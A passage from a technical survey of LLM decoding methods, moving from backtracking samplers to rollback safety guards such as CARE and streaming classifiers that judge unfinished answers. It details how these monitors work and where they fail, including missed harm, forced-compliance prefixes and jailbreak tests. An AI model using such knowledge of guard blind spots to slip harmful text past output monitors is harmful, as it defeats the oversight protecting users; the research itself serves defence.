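In the experiments, VGB removes the pauses and returns the first complete answer it reaches, instead of running for a fixed number of steps. This saves a great deal of time but loses the exact guarantee. In the two-letter example with "a" overrated by half, the resulting answers would be:

| Method | Answers beginning with a | Answers beginning with b |
|---|---|---|
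| Target | 50% | 50% |
| One-way generation | 60% | 40% |
| VGB, stopping at the first complete answer | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| VGB, in the long run | 50% | 50% |

The shortcut removes about half of the skew here. How much it removes elsewhere is an empirical question.

### Synthetic tests

Rohatgi and colleagues first repeated the three-letter task with trained evaluators, giving both VGB and one-way generation exact final rewards. At lengths from 5 to 10 letters, VGB's answers were closer to the target, and its advantage grew with length. The number of steps VGB took grew roughly as the square of the length when training data was plentiful, as the theory predicts, but could grow considerably faster when data was scarce.

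The parity task is designed so that the evaluator detects mistakes late. The generator writes blocks of four or five binary digits, all random except the last, which is 0 if the block's earlier digits contain an even number of ones and 1 otherwise. An answer is correct if every block ends in 0. In a block of four that starts 0, 1, the third digit has to be 1, but a wrong choice only becomes visible in the fourth. Parity is hard for neural networks to learn, so the evaluator learned to recognise a bad final digit long before it could recognise the earlier choice that caused it.

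One-way generation therefore had to guess once per block, and with ten blocks the chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 1,024. After the earliest stages of training, VGB found correct answers in less wall-clock time than one-way generation, and its advantage grew with the size and number of blocks. This is the clearest evidence that VGB can be both faster and more accurate, though the researchers designed the task around the weakness that VGB corrects.

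### Brackets

The bracket experiment resembles that of Botta and colleagues. A transformer trained mostly on square brackets was given a prompt of 16 round brackets, and each method made 3,000 attempts to complete it without access to exact final rewards. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Correct | Different correct answers | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
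| One-way generation | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each bracket | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Weighted random choice among 32 four-token blocks | 64.5% | 140 | 544 |

VGB combines accuracy and variety better than the methods without backtracking, but it is not the best on either measure alone. Choosing the best of eight candidates for each bracket was more accurate and took about a third of the steps, though it produced little variety. The step counts also understate VGB's computation, because they don't include scoring every possible next token before each move.

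Someone who can check finished answers could instead repeat one-way generation until an answer is correct. Each attempt took 17 steps and was right 58% of the time, so a correct answer took about 29 steps on average, compared with about 420 for VGB. VGB's extra steps would be worthwhile only if the mix of answers mattered, or if one-way generation succeeded much less often, as in the parity task.

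The researchers tested the mix of answers separately, on 12 prompts that the generator completed correctly between 1% and 10% of the time. They compared where the opening brackets fell in each method's answers with where they fall in the target. VGB had the smaller error on all 12 prompts, averaging 0.25 against 0.39 for one-way generation. Having the generator write whole answers until one is correct reproduces the target exactly, but this took about 600 steps on average, compared with about 420 for VGB. On answers this short, VGB saves roughly a third of the steps but only approximates the target. Its savings should increase with answer length, because the exact method can become exponentially slow.

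Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, so it wastes fewer moves going back and forth. In the main bracket test, this cut the steps by four fifths and slightly raised accuracy. But on the 12 prompts, the momentum version followed the target no better than one-way generation. Momentum suits someone who wants correct answers quickly, but it seems to lose much of the closeness to the target that VGB was designed to preserve.

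### Code and constrained prose

The Python test used the same list function as Botta and colleagues, with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, as the generator. Both methods could check the final answer, so the test compared the variety of their outputs rather than correctness. VGB came closer to the right distribution of list lengths, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2 for one-way generation, a gap of about two standard errors. One-way generation did slightly better on the types of item in the lists, but the difference was within the noise. The share of distinct test cases was almost the same, at 37.4% for VGB and 37.0% for one-way generation. Overall, VGB's gain was small, and it takes many more steps.

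The result also depended on the evaluator's input. In a follow-up, VGB was more accurate than one-way generation when the evaluator used an average of the generator's hidden states over the whole answer so far. The advantage disappeared when the evaluator used only the newest token's hidden state, as the verifier of Botta and colleagues does. The researchers suspect that the newest state mostly reflects recent tokens, which would make it a poor guide to whether an older mistake needs undoing.

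The last experiment needed no trained evaluator. The same model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter e, which it managed in 6 of 10,000 unguided attempts. The usual solution is to forbid any token containing an e, which amounts to one-way generation with an evaluator that only checks whether the rule has been broken yet. This guarantees that the text obeys the rule, but it can leave the model with no sensible way to continue. In one sentence, a character wants to buy "two hamburgars". VGB used the same check but multiplied its value by a constant for each token still to come, which controls how often it steps back. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from the usual method across a wide range of values for the constant.

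### Keeping many drafts instead of stepping back

VGB has to make its million moves for a 1,000-token answer one after another, which is a serious drawback on hardware built for parallel work. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes two of VGB's designers, studies an alternative called particle filtering. This method keeps many unfinished answers, adds a token to each, and then copies those whose estimated value has risen and drops those whose value has fallen, rather than erasing tokens from them.

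Under the same assumptions as VGB's main theorem, a version of particle filtering comes equally close to the target. It needs a number of drafts roughly proportional to the answer's length, D, so the total work is similar, but it finishes in about D rounds instead of D². Under the weaker, average-case assumption, its answers still come close to the target, while VGB's theorem guarantees only that they include most of it. This takes more drafts, about D². The standard version of particle filtering needs more drafts for longer answers even when the evaluator is perfect, although one-way generation would then succeed with a single draft.

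If these results hold in practice, the case for random backtracking is weaker than it was in 2025, at least when there is enough memory to hold many drafts. VGB still has to hold only one draft at a time.

### When one good answer is enough

Many users want one correct answer and don't care about the mix of answers, so the target distribution may be the wrong goal for them. Golowich and colleagues tested particle filtering on competition mathematics, with a small Qwen model as generator and a larger one as evaluator. It did at least as well as best-of-32 on most problems. On ten problems, they then made the evaluator's scores more or less extreme and measured how far the drafts strayed from the target. Accuracy was often higher when the drafts strayed further, the opposite of what the theory would suggest. They attribute this to extreme scores removing wrong drafts more reliably, while losing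 some correct drafts does no harm if others survive.

That does not make it safe to always keep the highest-scoring prefixes. Rohatgi and colleagues give a counterexample in which the values are exact. Suppose each answer has 20 binary digits, which the generator chooses at random. An answer that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. An answer that starts with 1 always earns 1/512. Until the last ten digits begin, a prefix starting with 0 has an average reward of 1/1,024, half that of a prefix starting with 1. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best prefixes at each length, will therefore discard every prefix starting with 0, even if it keeps 512 prefixes at a time, and end with a reward of 1/512. A sample from the target earns the full reward one time in three. The value function measures the generator's average reward from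 a prefix, which can be a poor guide to the best reward that prefix could lead to.

A different score avoids this problem. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) treats generation as a search that may resume from any earlier point, which includes VGB as a special case. It scores each partial answer by the average number of further steps the best possible strategy would need to reach a correct answer. If those scores are exact, the best strategy never has to undo more than its latest attempt. It generates a continuation, keeps it if its score is lower than the current partial answer's, and otherwise discards it and tries again.

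A version with approximate scores solved 81% of puzzles in the Game of 24, where the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24. That figure takes the better of two runs, and the method used about 15,300 tokens per puzzle. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method that explores several partial solutions at once, solved 74% using 19,200 tokens per puzzle.

Exact scores of this kind are unavailable for a real language model, and small errors matter more here than for VGB. Azarmehr and colleagues proved that if every score may be wrong by a small percentage, in the worst possible way, no efficient search is guaranteed to succeed. A 1% error can hide the difference between 1,000 remaining steps and 995. Errors that vary independently each time the system requests a score are less harmful, because the system can average them out. But a trained evaluator will usually repeat its mistake when given the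 same text.

### Erasing from the middle

VGB can only remove the newest token, so to correct an early mistake it has to erase everything written since. Masked diffusion models avoid this restriction because they start with every position masked and fill in the positions in any order. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) lets the walk reveal or hide a token anywhere in the answer.

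VGB's weights do not work for this larger set of moves. Suppose 15 of 20 tokens are in place and the values are exact. The walk can hide any of the 15 tokens or fill any of the five empty positions. Each of these 20 options has the same total weight, so the walk goes backwards three times out of four. This backward bias grows as more tokens are placed, and the time needed to finish grows exponentially with length. Jeon and colleagues correct for this with a factor that depends on how many tokens are in place, which makes forward and backward moves equally likely. They also make the walk more likely to hide a token if the estimated value rises without it. They proved that, with these changes, the number of steps again grows as the square of the length if the evaluator is accurate to within a constant factor.

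Their results for generating answers from scratch, with roughly the same budget for each method, are mixed for the plain version and good for the one with momentum:

| Task | Best-of-16 | Plain version | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku grids solved | 99.3% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Drug-like molecules | 41.0% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| Active DNA sequences | 50.0% | 41.1% | 70.5% |
| Proteins holding a required shape | 73.7% | 62.0% | 82.0% |

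For molecules and DNA, success means matching the top 5% of what the unguided model produces. The plain version did worse than best-of-16 on three of the four tasks, and on Sudoku it was no better than the unguided model, which solved 92.9% of puzzles. The Sudoku evaluator only checked for rule violations so far, so it could not detect when a legal grid had become impossible to finish.

The new freedom helps most when repairing a finished answer. Starting from faulty bracket strings, the plain version corrected 99.4% in an average of 30 moves, compared with 25.6% in 128 moves for the original VGB and 80.9% in 76 for its momentum version. On proteins, editing poor designs succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the best method that started from scratch. Jeon and colleagues have not yet tested the method on mathematics or code, and they say the main obstacle is the cost of training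 a good evaluator for long texts.

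## A safety guard that rewrites text before the user sees it

The random walks of the previous section can go back and forth as long as necessary because nobody reads the answer until it is finished. A chat service usually shows an answer while the generator is still writing it, and can't take back a sentence the user has already read. CARE, which Hu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, therefore hides the newest text until a guard has checked it. Their experiments show that erasing harmful text achieves little unless something changes how the generator writes the replacement.

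### The hidden buffer

The buffer holds the latest b tokens of the answer, and the guard runs after every b/2 new tokens. Once the buffer is full, each new token pushes the oldest one out to the user. At each check, the guard reads the question and the whole answer so far, including the tokens still in the buffer.

Suppose the buffer holds 40 tokens, so the guard runs every 20, and the answer turns harmful at token 70. When the guard runs at token 80, the user has seen only tokens 1 to 40. If the guard classifies the text as unsafe, the system rolls back to token 40 and the generator writes a new passage, while the user notices only a pause.

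Because the guard runs twice per buffer, it can detect harm slightly late and still remove all of it. If harmful text starts at token 70 and the guard detects it at token 100, the buffer still holds tokens 61 to 100, so the rollback removes all the harmful text. Detection at token 120 would be too late, because the user would already have read tokens 70 to 80. A larger buffer lets the guard see more of the text before the user does, which helps because harm is often hard to recognise from its first few words.

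If the retries run out, the system lets the generator carry on, so a harmful answer can still reach the user.

### Ways to write the passage again

Hu and colleagues compared plain resampling with three kinds of guidance.

Contrastive decoding uses a second model as an example of what to avoid. In CARE, this is a version of the generator with its safety training removed, plus an instruction to answer every request regardless of morality or law. Both models compute a logit for each possible next token, which is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. The system then subtracts one from the other:

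new logit = generator's logit − α × unsafe model's logit

This makes each token's probability proportional to Pr(t) / Pr_unsafe(t)^α. As an invented example, suppose "Sorry" has a probability of 20% under the generator and 1% under the unsafe model, while "First" has 60% and 90%. With α = 1, the ratios are 20 and 0.67, so the start of an apology becomes 30 times as likely as the start of a list of instructions.

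The same formula can ruin harmless text. If both models give "the" a probability of 30%, its ratio is 1. An irrelevant token with a probability of 0.0002% under the generator and 0.0001% under the unsafe model has a ratio of 2, so it becomes the more likely choice. This happens because subtraction removes what the two models have in common, including most of what makes a sentence readable.

Reward-guided decoding adds a score for good tokens instead of subtracting one for bad tokens. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) introduced the method to steer a generator towards human preferences with a reward model, which is a model trained to score responses. CARE uses the guard's score for "safe" as the reward. The system takes the ten most probable next tokens, has the guard score the text with each one appended, multiplies each score by a strength β, and adds the result to the token's logit.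 It excludes all other tokens. Writing a 40-token passage this way takes 400 guard evaluations.

The third method, which Hu and colleagues call introspection, changes the prefix and leaves the probabilities alone. The system gives the generator the question and the rejected answer, and prompts it to write a brief self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The system puts this criticism at the start of the emptied buffer, cutting it off if it is too long to fit, and the generator continues from there until the buffer is full. Because the generator tends to continue in the direction its prefix has set, it is less likely to give more dangerous advice after apologizing for it.

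### How much harm each method removed

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, to answer questions from BeaverTails, a public dataset for testing the safety and quality of responses. The buffer held 40 tokens, and the limit was five rollbacks. The guard was a 13-billion-parameter classifier, which was also used to decide which finished answers counted as harmful.

To measure quality, GPT-4o compared each answer with its own, so a score of 50 means the two were about equally good. The table shows the strongest setting tested for each of the two methods that alter probabilities. Without any intervention, 12.28% of answers were harmful.

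| Method | Harmful answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding throughout | 6.55% | 0.01 |
| Reward-guided decoding throughout | 11.59% | 53.12 |
| Rollback, plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.34 |
| Rollback, contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| Rollback, reward-guided decoding | 6.59% | 56.20 |
| Rollback, self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 |

Using contrastive decoding throughout the answer made almost every response worthless. Using it only after a rollback preserved most of the quality, because most answers never triggered a rollback. The best argument for combining a guard with rollback is that a crude correction becomes tolerable when the system applies it only to the few passages that need it.

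The targeted version also produced fewer harmful answers than constant contrastive decoding, probably largely because the classifier that scored the final answers also checked the targeted version's text during writing. The targeted version could roll back and try again whenever its text failed the check, while constant decoding had only one attempt. The harmful rates in the table also don't count harm that the guard can't recognise, since a harmful answer that passes the guard during writing will usually pass again at the end.

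But plain resampling had the same advantage and removed only 18% of the harmful answers, while self-criticism removed 63%. This comparison is therefore more trustworthy than either figure alone, and it suggests the guidance matters much more than the rollback.

Reward-guided decoding may have done less well because the guard judges the text written so far, and adding one token rarely changes that judgement. The difference between 4.57% for contrastive decoding and 4.53% for self-criticism is too small to mean anything, but self-criticism had clearly better quality. This quality gap should be read with caution, because the instructions to GPT-4o asked for helpful, relevant and concise answers and didn't mention safety, so a refusal could lose to an answer that complied with a harmful request.

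Hu and colleagues also separated the two parts of the self-criticism prompt. In one version, the system inserted only the opening words of the apology and let the generator continue. In another, the generator wrote a criticism that didn't have to begin with those words.

| What follows the rollback | Harmful answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.34 |
| Fixed opening words only | 6.09% | 55.24 |
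| Criticism without the opening words | 5.79% | 54.72 |
| Criticism with the opening words | 4.53% | 55.95 |

The fixed opening accounts for more than two thirds of the improvement over plain resampling, without an extra prompt or extra generation. So much of the benefit seems to come from an abrupt change of direction, and less from the generator identifying what was wrong. The exact words hardly matter, and beginning the criticism with "...wait" left 4.44% of answers harmful.

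### Why plain retries achieve so little

Even with five retries, plain resampling removed fewer than one in five harmful answers, roughly what would happen if each retry had a 4% chance of producing a harmless answer. A likely reason is that the generator has already begun to comply with the request by the time the guard raises an alarm, and the rollback doesn't remove the start of that answer.

Suppose half of all answers to a dangerous question open with a refusal and half with "Here are some methods". The guard accepts both openings because neither contains anything harmful yet. The refusals stay harmless, but 90% of the continuations after the other opening are harmful. A system that discarded each harmful answer and started again from the beginning would return a refusal 91% of the time. A system that rewrites only the latest passage would keep the compliant opening in half its answers.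 After the original attempt and five retries, 53% of those answers would still be harmful, or 27% of all answers.

This example also contradicts a theorem about a newer system, *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), which checks the answer one claim at a time. A claim ends where the generator gives a full stop, a line break or a similar token a high enough probability, provided the claim has reached a minimum length. If the guard rejects a claim, the system returns to the end of the previous one and resamples. According to the theorem, this gives the same distribution of answers as discarding every answer the guard rejects and starting again. The example satisfies the theorem's assumptions, yet claim-by-claim retries return a refusal 50% of the time instead of 91%, even with unlimited retries, so the theorem can't hold in general. Like one-way generation with a checker that considers only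 the text so far, these retries don't account for how likely each accepted prefix is to lead to a later rejection.

If too many attempts fail at the same point, C-SafeGen alters the generator's key-value cache, for example by masking some entries or adding random noise, so that the next attempt starts from a slightly different state. Like the apology in CARE, this changes what the generator is continuing from, but it doesn't push the text in a particular direction as the apology does.

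### Spending the wait on a larger buffer or more retries

To measure how long users wait, Hu and colleagues count tokens. If the buffer holds b tokens and an answer triggers r rollbacks, then

wait tokens = b × (1 + r)

The user waits for b tokens before anything appears on the screen, and each rollback adds another b tokens to the wait. Average Wait Tokens is the mean of this total over all answers. It was 57.06 for self-criticism and 66.15 for plain resampling, which correspond to 0.43 and 0.65 rollbacks per answer. Self-criticism shortened the average wait because the guard accepted the replacement sooner.

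The wait varies widely between users. With an average of 0.43 rollbacks per answer, at least 57% of answers must have had none, so their users waited for only 40 tokens. An answer with five rollbacks makes the user wait for 240.

A designer willing to make users wait longer can allow more retries or enlarge the buffer. Hu and colleagues tried both with self-criticism. With extra retries, the harmful rate soon levelled off near 4.5%. Enlarging the buffer while allowing a single retry kept lowering the rate, to about 1% at 120 wait tokens. Quality declined gradually in both cases.

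The larger buffer's advantage fits the explanation above. A longer rollback is more likely to erase the point where the generator began to comply, while after repeated short rollbacks the generator still continues from the same compromised prefix. Botta and colleagues saw a similar effect with brackets, where erasing eight tokens helped far more than erasing one.

The direction of the result is plausible, but the exact figures are less certain, and a designer shouldn't rely on getting 1% for a wait of 120 tokens. The paper lists buffers of 20 to 60 tokens for this test. With a 60-token buffer and one retry, the average wait could reach 120 tokens only if every answer triggered a rollback, which seems unlikely when only about one in eight was harmful before the guard acted. The main text and the figure's caption also give different buffer sizes for the start of the comparison.

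More retries delay only the answers that the guard rejects, while a larger buffer delays the first word of every answer, including answers to harmless questions.

*RBCBF*, a method presented at ICML 2026, is designed to avoid a fixed rollback distance. It treats harm as the result of risk that builds up along the prefix, and uses that build-up to decide where to return. It then adjusts next-token probabilities to satisfy several safety rules. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training), it produced fewer harmful answers than earlier rollback methods and was much less likely to repeat a violation after a correction.

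### Rolling back only once

Hu and colleagues also tested a variant that uses less computation because it stops running the guard after the first alarm. The system rolls back once, then applies contrastive decoding to the rest of the answer.

| Strength α | Harmful, full version | Harmful, single rollback | Quality, full version | Quality, single rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.06% | 10.72% | 58.34 | 57.44 |
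| 0.5 | 9.17% | 9.53% | 57.70 | 57.78 |
| 0.75 | 7.32% | 9.57% | 54.53 | 51.02 |
| 1 | 4.57% | 3.54% | 49.63 | 45.41 |

At full strength, the single rollback was safer than the repeated ones, and Hu and colleagues suggest that one strong, consistent intervention can be more robust than a series of corrections. But some of the answers may be harmless because they are no longer coherent. Contrastive decoding at this strength had a quality of almost zero when it ran throughout, and the classifier's instructions exclude vague text from the definition of harm. The fall in quality from 49.63 to 45.41 is also consistent with this explanation.

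The reported wait was about 39.9 tokens at every strength, which is below the 40 tokens that the formula gives for an answer with no rollback, so the figure seems to leave out the variant's rollback. If one answer in eight had needed a rollback, the average would be about 45, still well below the 57.71 of the full version at full strength.

### A second test with different judges

The main study used one generator and one dataset, with the same classifier as guard and judge. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran CARE with self-criticism on a different generator, Qwen3-4B, and a different dataset with the same general purpose. They used their own guard, which classifies each token as it arrives, and had two other models judge the finished answers. They kept the buffer at 40 and the retry limit at five. They tested the generator with and without "thinking",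 in which it writes out its reasoning before the answer.

| Setting | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Quality | Wait tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking, no intervention | 47.5% | 64.7% | 50.0 | |
| No thinking, CARE | 85.7% | 95.7% | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Thinking, no intervention | 43.8% | 59.0% | 58.1 | |
| Thinking, CARE | 72.0% | 88.9% | 67.8 | 101.0 |

The improvement is large under both judges, so CARE's benefit isn't just a result of scoring the answers with the same guard that CARE uses. WildGuard is the more lenient judge but probably the more independent one, since a version of Qwen3-235B helped label the training data for CARE's guard. The stricter judge still found 14% of the answers unsafe without thinking and 28% with thinking, so a low harmful rate can depend heavily on the choice of judge.

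Quality rose in the second test, whereas it fell slightly with self-criticism in the first study. The second test's prompts drew unsafe answers far more often, so an intervention had more to improve, and a different model judged the results. The second test has two limitations. Four of CARE's five designers also worked on Qwen3Guard. The test also included no comparison with plain resampling, so the evidence that guidance matters more than rollback still comes from one small generator.

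### An apology in the middle of the answer

Users can see the result of self-criticism, although Hu and colleagues describe the correction process as invisible. The criticism goes into the buffer, and the buffer's text eventually appears on the screen. In one of their examples, a user asks how to make a walkway slippery. The answer suggests water, then breaks off into an apology for providing information that someone could misuse, followed by an explanation of how to make walkways less slippery. The apology can begin halfway through a sentence because the system erases a fixed number of tokens.

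One apology might be acceptable or even useful, since it explains why the answer changed direction. Another example, about finding out where someone lives, contains three apologies. Each time, the generator changed its tone to apologise, but then resumed a similar list of suggestions and triggered the guard again.

*Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) describes an earlier design called SafeNudge. A small classifier reads the generator's hidden state for the newest token. When it detects unsafe text, the system replaces that token with a fixed sentence in which the generator apologises and promises a very safe response. The generator reads this sentence, but the user never sees it. The system then repeats the last few visible tokens after the hidden sentence so that the generator continues from where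 the visible text stopped. The system intervenes at most once per answer and doesn't erase any earlier text.

Fonseca and colleagues tested SafeNudge on harmful requests, forcing each answer to begin with words such as "Sure, here is a". The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 55.4% to 25.0%. For a version of the model with its safety training removed, it fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%. A reminder to be safe apparently works by bringing out behaviour that the generator has already learned, which would explain why it helped less without safety training.

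Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, found that methods relying on a model's own reflection performed poorly on models with weaker safety training, such as Vicuna, and CARE's self-criticism probably has the same weakness. Their alternative guides the generator with a small safety-trained model from the same family. At every token, the system measures how far the two models' probabilities differ and adds this to a running total in which older differences count for less. When the total passes a threshold, the system shifts the next token's probabilities towards those of the safer model. This needs neither a buffer nor an apology, but the second model has to run at every token, and the system can't remove harmful words it has already written.

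### What wait tokens leave out

Counting tokens makes results comparable across computers, but it leaves out the guard's running time. CARE's guard has almost twice as many parameters as its generator, and to save memory, the researchers kept it off the graphics processor between checks and reloaded it each time. The guard runs 20 times during a 400-token answer with no rollbacks. If it rereads the whole answer at each check, it processes 4,200 answer tokens in total, plus the question 20 times.

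The measure also favours some methods of regeneration because it leaves out some of the computation they need. Reward-guided decoding averaged 61.06 wait tokens, only four more than self-criticism, although it calls the guard ten times for every token it rewrites. Contrastive decoding runs a second model alongside the generator. In self-criticism, the generator must first read a new prompt containing the question and the rejected answer. Inserting a fixed apology requires none of this extra work, and its average wait of 54.24 tokens was the shortest of the methods in the main ablation.

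A guard can avoid some of the delay it adds. Zhao and colleagues' guard reads each token once, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. Kang and colleagues' guard keeps the claims it has already approved in a key-value cache, which cut their system's time per answer from about 7 seconds to less than 5 at a similar level of risk.

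## Judging the safety of an unfinished answer

CARE can only roll back harm that its guard can detect in half-written text. Most guards are trained on complete answers and raise many more false alarms on unfinished ones. Guards trained on unfinished text now come within about two points of whole-answer guards on standard tests. But they are mostly designed to stop an answer, and a system that uses one to approve rewritten text can end up selecting harmful text that the guard misses.

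### Why a prefix is harder to judge

A prefix can be harmless only because the harmful part hasn't been written yet. "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions. Later text can also make a suspicious prefix harmless. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "how to overdose", which a guard may block at the last word even if the sentence is about preventing overdoses.

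Training data makes this harder, because most safety datasets have one label per complete answer. The simplest way to use them is to give every prefix the label of the finished answer. According to *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system called Constitutional Classifiers learned from partial outputs this way. But this method labels an opening such as "The" unsafe whenever the finished answer is unsafe.

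A guard trained to judge whole answers works poorly on unfinished ones if it isn't retrained. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard on StreamSafe, their own dataset of answers that include the model's reasoning. On complete answers, it scored 95.3 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But when they ran it after every sentence, it flagged 45.4% of the safe answers at least once. The version of Qwen3Guard trained on individual tokens flagged 12.6%.

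Some of this comes from false alarms adding up over repeated checks. The average answer in the timing test had 16 sentence-sized pieces. If the checks on those pieces were independent, a false-alarm rate of 3.7% per check would be enough to flag about 45% of safe answers. Using a bigger general-purpose model doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, flagged 24.6% of the safe answers in BeaverTails.

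Yu and colleagues trained their own guard on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with labels that describe only the text so far. Adding the partial conversations raised the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7% on WildGuardTest, another public dataset. They don't give the false alarm rate without the partial conversations, so some of the improvement could come from the guard flagging more answers overall, including safe ones. However, the finished guard flagged only 4.5% of the safe answers in that dataset. Across five datasets, it caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe ones.

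### Labelling the token where harm begins

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* trains its token-level guard on automatically generated labels for every token. For each token of a harmful answer, several language models continue the text from that point, and a whole-answer guard judges the continuations. If it finds at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, a larger model then judges only the text up to that token. The first token to fail both tests gets the label of the full answer, as do all the tokens after it, and the tokens before it are labelled safe.

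The second test exists because models may continue even an innocent opening in a harmful way. It also trains the guard to recognise harm already in the text rather than harm that is only likely to follow.

The guard raises an alarm only after two unsafe tokens in a row, which filters out isolated mistakes. The largest model's average F1 on English answers was 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the whole-answer version of the same size. People also marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and the guard's first alarm fell within that sentence in 86% of them. On another 569 examples that included the model's reasoning, the guard caught only about two thirds of them within 128 tokens. CARE's buffer holds 40 tokens, so some of those alarms could come too late to hide the harmful text.

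All 813 answers were harmful, so the 86% figure doesn't show how often the guard would interrupt a safe answer. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares guards at fixed false alarm rates. At a 5% rate, Qwen's guard caught 84.7% of the harmful answers, with a median delay of 7 tokens. At 1%, the delay rose to 17 tokens and the share of exact hits was 43.3%. ToRA, a lighter guard intended for models run locally, caught 83.6% at the 5% rate, with a median delay of 5 tokens. It may raise alarms sooner partly because it needs only one unsafe token to do so.

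Typical delays of this size would fit inside CARE's buffer, but a median says nothing about the slowest cases.

### Forecasting how the text will continue

Kavumba and colleagues' guard, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. Its target is a value function with harmfulness as the score:

V(x, s) = E[harm(x, s + continuation)]

Here x is the question, s is the prefix, and harm is a score from 0 to 1 that a whole-answer guard gives the completed text. To estimate the average, four language models each write four continuations of the prefix, and the mean of the 16 scores becomes the training target. This method doesn't require locating the point where an answer turns harmful, and a harmless first word such as "The" gets a low target if most of its continuations are harmless.

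The table compares guards in their strict setting, which counts controversial text as unsafe if the guard has that category. F1 is averaged over six datasets. The next three columns use the 813 harmful answers. An alarm is on time if it comes before the end of the first harmful sentence. The false alarm rate is measured on harmless answers that share vocabulary with dangerous requests.

| Guard | F1 | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
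|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, whole answers, 8B | 83.6 | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard, token labels, 4B | 81.0 | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, token labels, 8B | 80.4 | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 81.9 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard misses fewer harmful answers without raising more false alarms, but its lead over the smaller Qwen guard is modest. Its timing results are also less impressive than they look, because in 91% of the 813 answers the first sentence is already harmful, which leaves very little to forecast. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes the same problem in typical collections of answers, where nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token. A guard can do well on such data by judging only the question.

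A forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of harmful answers on time when Kavumba and colleagues used only a Llama model for the continuations, but 85.9% when they used only a Qwen model. If a service's own generator usually returns to safe content, the forecasts would be too pessimistic unless the service's designers made new training targets with that generator.

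Taking the highest of the 16 scores instead of their average raised on-time alarms to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms from 4.5% to 6.8%. Taking the lowest score reduced false alarms slightly, to 4.1%, but on-time alarms fell to 82.5%. Labelling roughly every eighth token worked about as well as the denser reference scheme.

Forecasting seems better suited to rollback than boundary detection is. A guard that checks for explicit harm accepts an opening such as "Here are some methods", even if 90% of the continuations are harmful. A good forecast would put the probability of harm at 0.9, so the system could reject the opening before the generator writes more. Kavumba and colleagues tested only detection, so it is unknown whether forecasting improves the rewritten answers.

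If a system stops the answer at the same early alarm, one time in ten the user loses an answer that would have been harmless.

### Reasoning about the rest of the answer

FreoStream keeps a fast token-level guard and adds a slower check. When the guard flags a token, a second copy of the guard's small model, with an added adapter, summarizes how the text is likely to continue. It then reasons about the prefix and the predicted continuation together to judge whether the answer is safe. The system blocks the answer only if both the guard and the slower check find it unsafe.

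To train the slower check, Wang and colleagues cut answers short and had GPT-4o write the predictions and the reasoning. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare each prediction with the real continuation and discarded poor matches. They also removed examples whose reasoning contradicted the known safety label.

With GPT-4o as the generator, the original 0.6-billion-parameter guard wrongly blocked an average of 28.4% of harmless but sensitive answers across four datasets, while FreoStream wrongly blocked 7.2%. Without its reasoning, FreoStream wrongly blocked 28.7%, so the reasoning accounts for nearly all of the improvement. A larger guard also helps, but less. The 8-billion-parameter version wrongly blocked 11.4%.

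A second check that can only cancel alarms must also cancel some correct ones. Adding the reasoning raised the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded from 12.0% to 12.5%, a small increase given that it removed three quarters of the false alarms.

The gain does depend on the generator. With DeepSeek-R1, wrongly blocked answers fell from 19.4% to 9.4%, a reduction of about half.

The reasoning check runs while the model continues writing the answer. This keeps the delay low for harmless answers, but harmful text could reach the screen before the check finishes unless the system also holds back its latest tokens. The check may write up to 1,024 tokens, far more than the fast guard needs for a single label.

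### Finding risk in a guard's internal features

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NExT-Guard* that a whole-answer guard already computes what a streaming guard needs, because it has to collect signs of risk along the way in order to reach a verdict at the end. They extract these signs with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as violence.

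NExT-Guard needs labels only for complete examples. For each feature j, it records the strongest activation in every safe and unsafe example and computes

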